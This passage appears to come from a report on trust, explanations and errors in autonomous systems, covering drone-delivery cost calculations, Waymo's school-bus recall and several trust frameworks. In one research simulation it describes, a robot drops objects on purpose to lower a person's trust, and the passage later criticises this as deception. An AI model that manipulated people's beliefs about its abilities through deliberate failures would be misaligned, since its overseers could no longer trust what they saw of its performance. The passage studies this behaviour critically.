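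Promises are risky for a similar reason. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than if the robot had not responded to its failure.

The timing of a message can affect whether it restores trust. In 2015 Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises restored trust if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it gave them straight after the mistake. For the drone company, this suggests explaining a past collision on the screen where the supervisor approves the next doubtful garden, as well as in an email that morning.

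A robot can also simply correct its mistake. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which robots that did so without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission. This works well for a misplaced puzzle piece, but a drone that has landed in the wrong garden shouldn't take off again without permission, because a child may be reaching for the parcel.

Trust may also recover without any repair. The betting experiment had no apologies or explanations, and people still came back to the robot. Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of trust repair includes only experiments with a no-repair group. Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment had no such group, so its results can be used to rank the messages but cannot show that any of them was better than no message.

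### When trust should stay low

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people, but see no ethical problem with true ones. If a customer marked the wrong house, the drone company should say so. The denial result suggests that blaming the map after every collision might keep supervisors accepting sites, but doing so when the map was right is dishonest. It is also impractical, because a supervisor who blames the map won't look for washing lines, and engineers may spend a week checking addresses.

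Explanations that sound honest can cause the same problem. In one of the experiment's long explanations, a robot said that a smudge on its cameras had caused the error and that someone had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". But the robots' success rate stayed at 75 percent throughout, whatever explanation they gave.

The experiment's scoring shows what misplaced trust costs. Participants gained 50 points when a robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 for steering it themselves. A robot left to itself therefore earned an average of

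0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Steering the robot was more work than sending it alone but earned more than twice as many points. The robots would have needed to succeed about 87 percent of the time on their own to match it. On simple deliveries, people with high trust always sent the robot alone and averaged 12.5 points. People with low trust did so about half the time and averaged about 21. In this experiment, a message that restored high trust made people do worse.

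Trust is worth repairing when it is lower than the system's performance justifies. Suppose the supervisor reacts to the collision by calling drones back from every garden, including those in the classifier's most confident group where the monitor has raised no alarm. About 0.05 percent of those sites are unsafe. An unsafe landing costs 500, so letting a drone land at one of them costs about 0.25 on average, while calling it back costs 20. The company should show the supervisor these figures and encourage them to let drones land at those sites.

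In gardens with clothes posts, however, trust should stay low until the company has tested a correction. The company should repeat its warning about thin washing lines and add, "We have not fixed this yet." This may prevent another collision, though it won't improve the drones' reputation.

### From the evidence to a tested correction

Engineers first have to preserve the data. A drone may overwrite its log on the next flight, and an update may replace the software that made the error, so the company should copy both before the drone flies again. The company also has to know that something happened. Ford did not know about the San Antonio crash until two weeks later.

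NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars' behaviour around school buses, is a useful guide to what investigators need. NHTSA asked for video of each possible violation, from at least 30 seconds before it until 30 seconds after, and of any remote assistance. It also asked for the exact software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain or running in a degraded state. Waymo had to align the video with the car's planned paths, its speed and its predictions of what other road users would do. This lets an investigator see whether a car failed to detect a bus, misjudged what the bus would do, or predicted correctly but planned badly.

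To find the cause, engineers can rerun the old software with one thing changed. They then correct the model, the rules around it or the conditions in which it may operate. The corrected system has to pass the original scene, but that isn't enough, since a detector can learn to recognise one particular washing line. The company should also test it on thin and thick lines, rotary dryers and electric cables, in sun and in shade. It should also repeat landings that used to go well, because a more sensitive detector may start rejecting lawns with garden hoses.

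The check at 6 metres misses 5 percent of washing lines. To be 95 percent confident that its new version misses less than 1 percent, the company would need to test it on about 300 lines without a miss, by the rule of 3/*N*. Ordinary flights meet about ten relevant lines a month, so reaching 300 would take two and a half years. The company would therefore have to hang up washing lines of its own.

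The company also has to monitor the drones in service. With the old check, a drone descended into a line about once every two months. If the correction did nothing, the chance of a month without a collision would still be 61 percent, and the chance of six months without one would be 5 percent. A company that announces success after four weeks is asking people to trust a result that it would probably have seen without any correction.

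### Waymo's school-bus recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. A news report led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The news also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its buses' stop-arm video, where it found many more violations, none of which its drivers had reported (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

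Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to two parts of the software that worked badly together. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

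Neither part may have looked dangerous by itself, so engineers should rerun old scenes on every release, even one that changes an apparently unrelated module. The correction prioritized waiting for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm over getting out of the way. A thorough test would therefore also include an ambulance that needs to get past. Waymo's report mentions "successful validation" but gives no test results.

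Waymo decided on October 30 to release the correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. In December it declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 citations to the behaviour, while the Austin district had counted 19 violations by November 20. The counts may differ because some violations did not lead to citations or had another cause.

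Waymo communicated poorly about the update. It wrote to the district about it on November 5. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's reply, reports five more violations after this reassurance and concludes that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". During one violation, a student was still in the road as the car drove past the bus. But the last of the 19 violations was on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout ended three days later. The five cars may still have had the old software, so these cases alone don't show that the correction failed. Waymo could have avoided some of the damage by telling the district how many of its Austin cars had the update and when the rest would get it.

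The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused. Waymo was more cautious about two other defects in 2026. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for construction zones, and tightened its weather limits while it worked on one for flooded roads.

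Waymo argued that it should continue operating because its cars met thousands of school buses a week and their safety record around them was "superior to human drivers" (Carrier Management, 2026). The argument has merit because human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled with a human driver. But judging it requires the number of violations per bus encountered for both kinds of driver. An official of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Engineers correct a fleet through its software, so every car can repeat the same error until a correction works.

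By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more violations in about two months, compared with 1.5 a week in the autumn. If schools were open for about five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, with nearly a one-in-four chance of five or fewer. The counts were therefore too small to show whether the correction had helped, but the five new violations showed that it had not solved the problem.

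### The November 2026 inquiry

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It may lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

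"Most" is hard to interpret without the total, which is confidential in NHTSA's summary. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the query came nearly a year after that. If there were 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 50 weeks, most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.2. Changes in fleet size would also affect the comparison.

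Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A citation usually requires a camera, and Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* argues that the recorded violations are only a small part of the total because many buses don't have one. Schools are also closed in summer. Even so, Austin's old rate would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. If the district was still checking its video as carefully as before, a total of zero would be strong evidence that the cars had improved.

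It would not be evidence that the November 2025 correction was adequate, since later changes may be responsible. Some of the later incidents may have happened because the original fault survived in certain situations, or because a newer release introduced another. In at least one case, on January 12, the car waited and requested help, and a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. A correction to the car's priorities could not have prevented that. The NTSB is still investigating that incident and other violations in Austin.

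The most useful figure would be the number of violations per stopped school bus encountered, for each software version. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters and the software version involved in each incident. Until NHTSA or Waymo publishes the results, parents in Austin cannot tell whether the cars have become safer around stopped school buses or have only encountered fewer of them.

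## Frameworks that treat the three together

Waymo's trouble with school buses involved a software error, a remote agent's wrong answer and a reassurance that Austin's school district soon stopped believing. A company with separate teams for safety, displays and customer relations can easily overlook how these problems affect each other. Several research groups have proposed frameworks that connect errors, explanations and trust, and safety engineers have their own method, the safety case.

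### What the machine should show

In 2014 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has one level of information for each:

- Level 1 is the machine's current state, goal and plan.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered.
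- Level 3 is its prediction of what will happen, including the chance of failure and any uncertainty.

The designer starts with the information the machine has about its own task and produces a list of what to display. For the delivery drone, the list might contain "landing on the lawn", "the driveway is a metre too narrow" and "8 percent chance that the lawn is unsafe".

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) expands the model so that information also flows from the person to the machine. A supervisor could then tell the software to ignore a constraint that doesn't matter today. The paper also reviews simulation experiments from three research programmes. In one experiment, students reviewed plans that software proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. They were best at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all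 three levels, and they took no longer to decide. In a repeat of the experiment, the fullest display again gave the best results, but decisions took longer.

In another research programme, software called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people were less complacent and chose better routes than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the fog report, for example one hour, they performed only about as well as they did without a reason, yet reported more trust. The researchers suspect that people did not know how to interpret an hour-old report.

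*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions, with help from an adviser that was right 75 percent of the time. When the display also showed how the adviser had calculated its scores, the students decided faster, trusted the adviser more and accepted more of its right advice, but they did not reject more of its wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice would be more useful to a drone supervisor, because an unsafe landing costs the company 25 times as much as an aborted delivery.

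About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly confident" (90 percent) or "somewhat confident" (60 percent). The label made them more willing to reject low-confidence advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not help overall. Even the less confident advice was more likely right than wrong, so the label alone gave no reason to reject it. A confidence display did help pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, where low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time.

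There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency. Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on autonomous collision avoidance, reports effects on situation awareness and performance but not on mental workload. The SAT model also includes no test of whether the displayed reasons are true, so a drone that aborted because of a washing line but displayed "dog on the lawn" would satisfy Level 2.

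### Assurances that change the machine, and assurances that don't

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "algorithmic assurance" for any programmed part of a machine's operation that designers include to calibrate users' trust. They describe a cycle in which a user's trust affects their actions, such as accepting a plan or taking over, and the machine's behaviour and messages then change that trust. To design an assurance, which takes the form of a behaviour or a message, engineers decide which of the machine's abilities it concerns (such as planning) and which of the user's beliefs it should affect (such as how competent the machine is).

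The survey sorts assurances into seven classes, from integral to supplemental. Removing an integral assurance would change how the machine works. The drone's pause at 6 metres is integral because it produces a better picture, and it also lets the supervisor see that the drone is checking. The caption "flat grass, no people nearby" is supplemental because the drone would fly the same way without it. Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect supplemental assurances to influence people as strongly as integral ones. Engineers can add a caption late in the project, but they have to plan the pause early.

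They also argue that designers should try to calibrate people's behaviour rather than their reported trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise reported trust without a corresponding change in behaviour. For the drone company, this means setting a target for unsafe sites accepted rather than for a questionnaire score. The survey organises techniques from many fields, but it does not test whether combining several of them in one machine leads to better-calibrated reliance.

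### Trust over months

In 2020 de Visser and colleagues proposed a theory of how trust develops in long-term teams of people and robots. Its central concept is "relationship equity", a running balance of goodwill. Good performance adds to the balance and unexplained failures reduce it, and a person with a large balance forgives the next failure more easily. If the person underestimates the robot's trustworthiness, the robot should repair trust, for instance with an explanation. If the person overestimates it, the robot should dampen trust, for instance by warning about a limitation.

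Most research on trust repair considers only cases where people trust a system too little. Too much trust is the bigger worry for the drone company, since handling hundreds of lawns correctly could build so much goodwill that a supervisor excuses the system's failure to detect a washing line. However, the theory was presented without an experiment, and there is no measure of this accumulated goodwill, which it calls relationship equity.

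Liebherr and colleagues define trust and trustworthiness for a particular user and scenario, and list three ways to check whether the two match. Researchers can compare trust in a good system with trust in a poor one, measure how closely trust follows changes in performance, or compare people's behaviour with ideal behaviour. The first is the most common because it is easy, but people may trust the better system more and still overtrust both.

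In Liebherr and colleagues' framework, the system should also show its trustworthiness more openly when a user's trust is low, and can explain less as trust grows and the user gives up some control. This would save time, but it could make overtrust worse, because a supervisor who approves everything would get fewer explanations just when they needed more. Basing the amount of explanation on the gap between reliance and performance would be better. If a supervisor accepts 90 percent of the sites in cluttered yards but only 60 percent are safe, the display should add information, however high the supervisor's trust. Liebherr and colleagues base their framework on a review of earlier work, and they list long-term use among the open problems.

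### Planning around a person's trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* turns the idea into an algorithm, the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is a person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot estimates it from what the person does and from how its own attempts turn out. For each possible action, it then calculates

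value = expected reward now + 0.99 × expected value of everything that follows

The person's trust affects both terms because it influences whether they will let the robot act. The robot's action also changes that trust, which affects the second term. The robot may therefore choose an action with a lower immediate reward if it leaves the person's trust at a more useful level.

In the experiments, a robot arm and a person cleared three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. The team earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass if the robot moved it successfully. Dropping a bottle cost nothing, but dropping the can cost 4 points and dropping the glass 9. If the person stepped in and moved the object, the team got nothing. The model gives the probability that the person lets the robot carry on as

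σ(*b* × gain − (1 − *b*) × loss)

where *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the glass, someone who thinks the robot has a 70 percent chance lets it try about 35 percent of the time. At 90 percent, this rises to about 86 percent.

The robot therefore moved the bottles first, when the person had little to lose, and left the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass. Among 201 people who watched videos online, planning around trust reduced interventions by 54 percent for the can and 31 percent for the glass. In a test with a real robot arm and 20 people, nobody intervened for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71 percent.

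The robot never failed in these experiments, so they show that the method can reduce undertrust but could not reveal overtrust. The evidence for including trust in the model is also slim. A model with trust fitted people's choices slightly better than one without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4), but it had at least three more parameters. By a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should improve the log-likelihood by at least 1, so the gain of 3 is at best just enough. An engineer could also have programmed the robot to start with the unbreakable objects without modelling trust.

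The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try would lose the team an average of 7.8 points, so the person should step in. The robot reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If they didn't, it dropped the bottles on purpose to lower their trust before it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The researchers did not test deliberate failures on people.

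### Proposals from October 2026

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) covers robots that touch people or work close to them. The researchers want developers to provide evidence on safety, on "behavioral intelligibility" (whether people can anticipate the robot's movements) and on "perceptual alignment" (whether people have an accurate idea of what it can do). Developers can influence all three through the robot's body, its control software and its signals.

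The framework comes with measures. For contact force, the safety margin is

1 − *F*/*F*(max)

where *F* is the force on the person and *F*(max) is the most the situation allows. If the limit is 50 newtons and the arm presses with 40, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the arm has broken the limit. The robot should act only if a cautious prediction of its lowest margin is positive, and otherwise use a fallback. For perceptual alignment, developers compare people's estimates with test results. If patients expect a robot to hand over 95 of 100 cups safely and it manages 80, they overestimate it by 15 points.

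The paper applies this procedure to a robot that hands a cup of water to a hospital patient. The developers list the people nearby, set limits for each group, measure all three qualities and change the design. They then repeat all the measurements, because improving one quality can harm another. For example, an exaggerated swing to the left reveals the robot's target early but is less predictable. Pagliarani and colleagues also propose introductory sessions in which users experience the robot's limits before using it alone. They have not tested the framework on a robot, and they include no measure of whether a reason the robot gives is what caused its movement.

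In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers cars that converse with the driver, remember earlier trips and plan accordingly. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." Because the car prompted both the glance and the reply, neither is good evidence that the driver has understood the road. Software trained to judge readiness from unprompted drivers could therefore misjudge this driver.

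A conversational interface also uses one voice for several functions. Feng suggests that good route advice might lead people to rely more on the car's driving, though nobody has shown this. A pleasant conversation after a driving failure might also restore trust before the driving has improved. The paper recommends planning the dialogue and the driving together, because every question takes some of the driver's time and attention while the car is moving. It sorts earlier findings into those that should still hold, those that may change and those that remain open, but it reports no new experiments.

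### A joint calculation

Of these frameworks, only the trust-POMDP assigns costs to explanations or errors, but the drone company can add them from its own figures. Its supervisor was measured to accept 40 percent of unsafe sites and reject 10 percent of safe ones. Asking this supervisor has an expected cost of 4 + 210*p*, where *p* is the risk that the site is unsafe, and is the lowest-cost response only when *p* is between about 1.4 and 7.6 percent. The 4 consists of 2 for the question and about 2 for safe deliveries that the supervisor wrongly stops. The 210*p* comes mainly from unsafe sites that the supervisor accepts.

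Suppose the company adds an explanation, a close-up with the suspected hazard marked. It halves the supervisor's misses to 20 percent, but the supervisor takes longer and the drone has to hover, so the cost of a question doubles from 2 to 4. Asking now costs

4 + *p*(0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 20) + (1 − *p*)(0.1 × 20) = 6 + 114*p*

The company pays the extra 2 at every site it refers but saves 96 only at the unsafe ones. The explanation is therefore worth paying for only when 96*p* is more than 2, that is, when the risk is above about 2.1 percent.

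| Risk at the site | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | Land without asking |
| 1.4% to 2.1% | Ask without the explanation |
| 2.1% to 12.3% | Ask with the explanation |
| Above 12.3% | Abort |

At group C sites without an alarm, the risk is 1.7 percent, so the drone should ask without the explanation. At group A sites with an alarm, the risk is 8.3 percent, and with this supervisor the drone had been aborting at a cost of 20. Asking with the explanation costs about 15.5, which would save nearly 2,000 a month over 434 sites.

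The saving comes with more unsafe landings. Aborting prevents all of them, but a supervisor who misses 20 percent of unsafe sites would accept about 7 of the 36 in that group each month. That may be tolerable for soggy lawns. If the suspected hazard is a washing line and an accident would cost 20,000, asking with the explanation is better than aborting only when the risk is below about 0.35 percent.

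Trust also affects the calculation. At the alarmed group A sites, asking with the explanation only has a lower expected loss than aborting if the supervisor misses fewer than about 31 percent of unsafe sites. If the supervisor grows used to the marks and the miss rate rises back to 40 percent, each question will have an expected loss of 23.4, more than that of aborting.

Improving the classifier also changes the value of the explanation. If engineers halved the number of unsafe sites in group A, the risk after an alarm would fall to 4.3 percent, and the explanation's advantage over a plain question would shrink from about 6.0 to 2.1 per site. The company should therefore repeat the calculation after every major update.

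### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that the drones are acceptably safe when landing in gardens within their operational design domain. Engineers break this claim down into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test, then support each with an argument and evidence. A safety case includes what Israelsen and Ahmed call "hard assurances", the structured evidence that a system meets its specification.

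UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover, including the people who interact with the vehicle. It leaves the choice of technology to the developer. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the vehicle is in service to show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

The University of York publishes two guides to building the argument. AMLAS covers only the learned component, while SACE covers the whole system in its surroundings. SACE's eight stages include defining the operating context, finding hazardous scenarios and making sure the system stays safe if it leaves that context. Claims about the line detector would come from AMLAS, and those about the supervisor belong in the wider case.

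Claims about reliance and explanations can have the same form as claims about sensors.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Sign that the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check at 6 metres misses at most 5% of washing lines | The tests cover the lines, light and backgrounds in the domain | Test flights over lines the company has hung up | More missed lines in service than 5% would produce |
| Supervisors with the marked picture miss at most 31% of unsafe sites at alarmed group A sites | The picture shows the hazard and leaves time to reject the site | A trial with recorded sites | Too many misses on recordings mixed into normal shifts |
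| The marked object caused the referral | Erasing it changes the software's decision, and erasing other objects does not | Reruns with edited pictures | A log that disagrees with the message |

To support the second claim, the company could test supervisors on 100 recorded unsafe sites. If they miss 20 and their decisions are independent, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below about 28 percent. The company's first draft of the washing-line requirement, which relied on the supervisor to monitor the descent, could not be used as a claim because no evidence could support it.

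Companies use safety cases for real vehicles. The American company Aurora completed one before its driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025. In 2022 Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, though they tested the brake only in a simulator.

A safety case can also fail. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". A reviewer from outside the company should therefore look for evidence against each claim, especially the claims about supervisors, which are easy to assume are true.

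### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Errors | Explanations | Trust | Procedure | Test on a real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT model | Only as uncertainty on the display | Yes | Yes | A list of what to show | Mostly simulations |
| Algorithmic assurances | Partly | Yes | Yes | A way to classify designs | Not as a whole |
| Longitudinal trust calibration | As events that lower trust | As a way to repair trust | Yes | An outline | No |
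| Trust-POMDP | Yes, if the failure rate is known | No | Yes | An algorithm | A real arm that never failed, with 20 people |
| Liebherr and colleagues | Through the user's requirements | Partly | Yes | An outline | No |
| Physical AI | Yes | Mainly through movement and signals | Yes | Three steps, with measures | No |
| Agentic driving | Partly | Partly | Yes | Research priorities | No |
| UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE | Yes | Only if engineers add claims about them | Only if engineers add claims about it | Yes, in detail | In use, but not as a test of trust |

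The frameworks that offer the most on trust have hardly been used outside the laboratory, while those in industrial use focus on errors. The drone company would do best to start with a safety case and add claims about reliance and explanations to it. It can use the SAT levels as a checklist for the supervisor's screen and borrow the physical AI proposal's comparison between what people expect and what tests show. It does not need a trust-POMDP until it has evidence that modelling a supervisor's trust improves decisions.

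### A joint test

The joint calculation assumed that the marked picture halves misses. To test that assumption, the company needs a trial that varies the system's errors, the accuracy of the explanations and the display together, because each may change the effect of the others.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| System errors | 27% or 10% of the referred sites are unsafe |
| Accuracy of explanations | Always true, or false at one site in five |
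| Display | Picture alone, picture with a sentence, or picture with the hazard marked |

This gives 12 combinations. Each supervisor should see only one level of explanation accuracy, since someone who has noticed false explanations may distrust true ones later. Each supervisor can use all three displays and see both error rates, in an order that varies between supervisors. The picture-only display gives no explanation, so both groups should do about equally well with it. If they don't, either the groups already differed or the false explanations affected how supervisors judged everything else.

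The trial would go as follows:

1. Engineers collect recordings of sites with known outcomes and use edited pictures to establish which explanations are true.
2. They assign supervisors to true or partly false explanations at random.
3. Supervisors judge the recordings at normal working speed and occasionally rate their trust. They learn only the outcomes they would learn at work.
4. Engineers calculate misses, wrong rejections, sensitivity, bias and decision time, and use them to work out the cost per site.
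5. A month later they repeat part of the trial with a better or worse classifier, to see whether reliance follows the change.

Some safe sites should contain harmless errors, such as a shed that the classifier labels as a car. The experiment with the 75 percent reliable adviser included such errors so that students couldn't reject a recommendation merely because they spotted a mistake. If the company later uses software to control when explanations appear, it should also record when the software withheld one. Otherwise, as Feng points out, prompts may seem to work only because the software issued them in easier situations.

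About 80 unsafe sites in each combination would usually be enough to detect a fall in misses from 40 to 20 percent. The company would need about 170 to detect that false explanations cancel this fall. Because one person's decisions tend to be similar, the company might double this to 340, with 17 supervisors in each group judging 20 unsafe sites per combination. At 20 seconds a site, each supervisor would spend about four and a half hours on the first round.

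The results would show why a display works. If the marked picture reduces misses only when the mark is in the right place, supervisors are following the mark. If it helps even when the mark is wrong, the benefit probably comes from the close-up itself, and the company could leave out the mark. If the display helps when 27 percent of sites are unsafe but not when 10 percent are, the benefit may disappear as the classifier improves.

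### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a machine that manages people's trust can manipulate them. The trust-POMDP robot drops bottles it could have carried, which makes the person rightly wary of letting it handle the glass but gives them a false belief about its ability to carry bottles. The researchers assumed that people would not expect the robot to deceive them, but that assumption would no longer hold once someone found out. Companies also have a motive to increase trust. Pagliarani and colleagues describe home robots whose expressive faces and soft surfaces build trust before buyers have seen what the robots can do.

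Defenders can rightly reply that every machine influences trust, whether or not its designers plan for it, and that lowering unwarranted trust protects people, but this does not justify deception. The robot arm could not speak, whereas a drone can display how often it misses a washing line. One way to distinguish honest influence from deception is to ask whether the method would still work if the company announced it. Supervisors can still use a miss rate when they know the drone will show it, but they will stop learning from the drone's failures if they know that some are deliberate. A company can also mislead supervisors with true statements if it picks only the flattering ones, so it should check what they believe against the test results.

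Trust models may also fail to transfer between people or tasks. In a second RoboLeader experiment, where people had information about both routes, giving reasons harmed the performance of people prone to complacency more than it harmed others' performance. Jeevanandam and Jain's model of drivers' reliance did well for some people and badly for others. Feng doubts that a trust model fitted to route planning will work for a car that also gives advice and hands over control.

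The same paper replies that engineers may only need to refit the model or adjust its thresholds, and should add separate kinds of trust only if this predicts people's choices better. They should test the model on new people and new ways of interacting. The drone company can avoid much of the problem by using its supervisors' measured error rates instead of a model of what they feel, though it will have to measure those rates again when the work changes.

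Few of these frameworks have field evidence. Most of the SAT experiments used simulations, and several of the other frameworks have not been tested in any experiment. The evidence for individual parts, such as displays that give reasons, does not show that the parts work together. Field trials are hard to justify when they let errors through. If the drone company tested the marked picture on live landings, with 90 unsafe sites for each display, miss rates of 40 and 20 percent would mean about 54 unsafe landings in total.

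The company has a safer option because, under its current rule, the drones abort at group A sites with an alarm, whatever a supervisor would have said. It can send those sites to supervisors, show the marked picture for half of the sites, and record the answers while the drones abort as usual. Supervisors would know that some of their answers don't affect the drones, but not which ones. With 36 unsafe sites a month, the company would have 90 for each display after five months.
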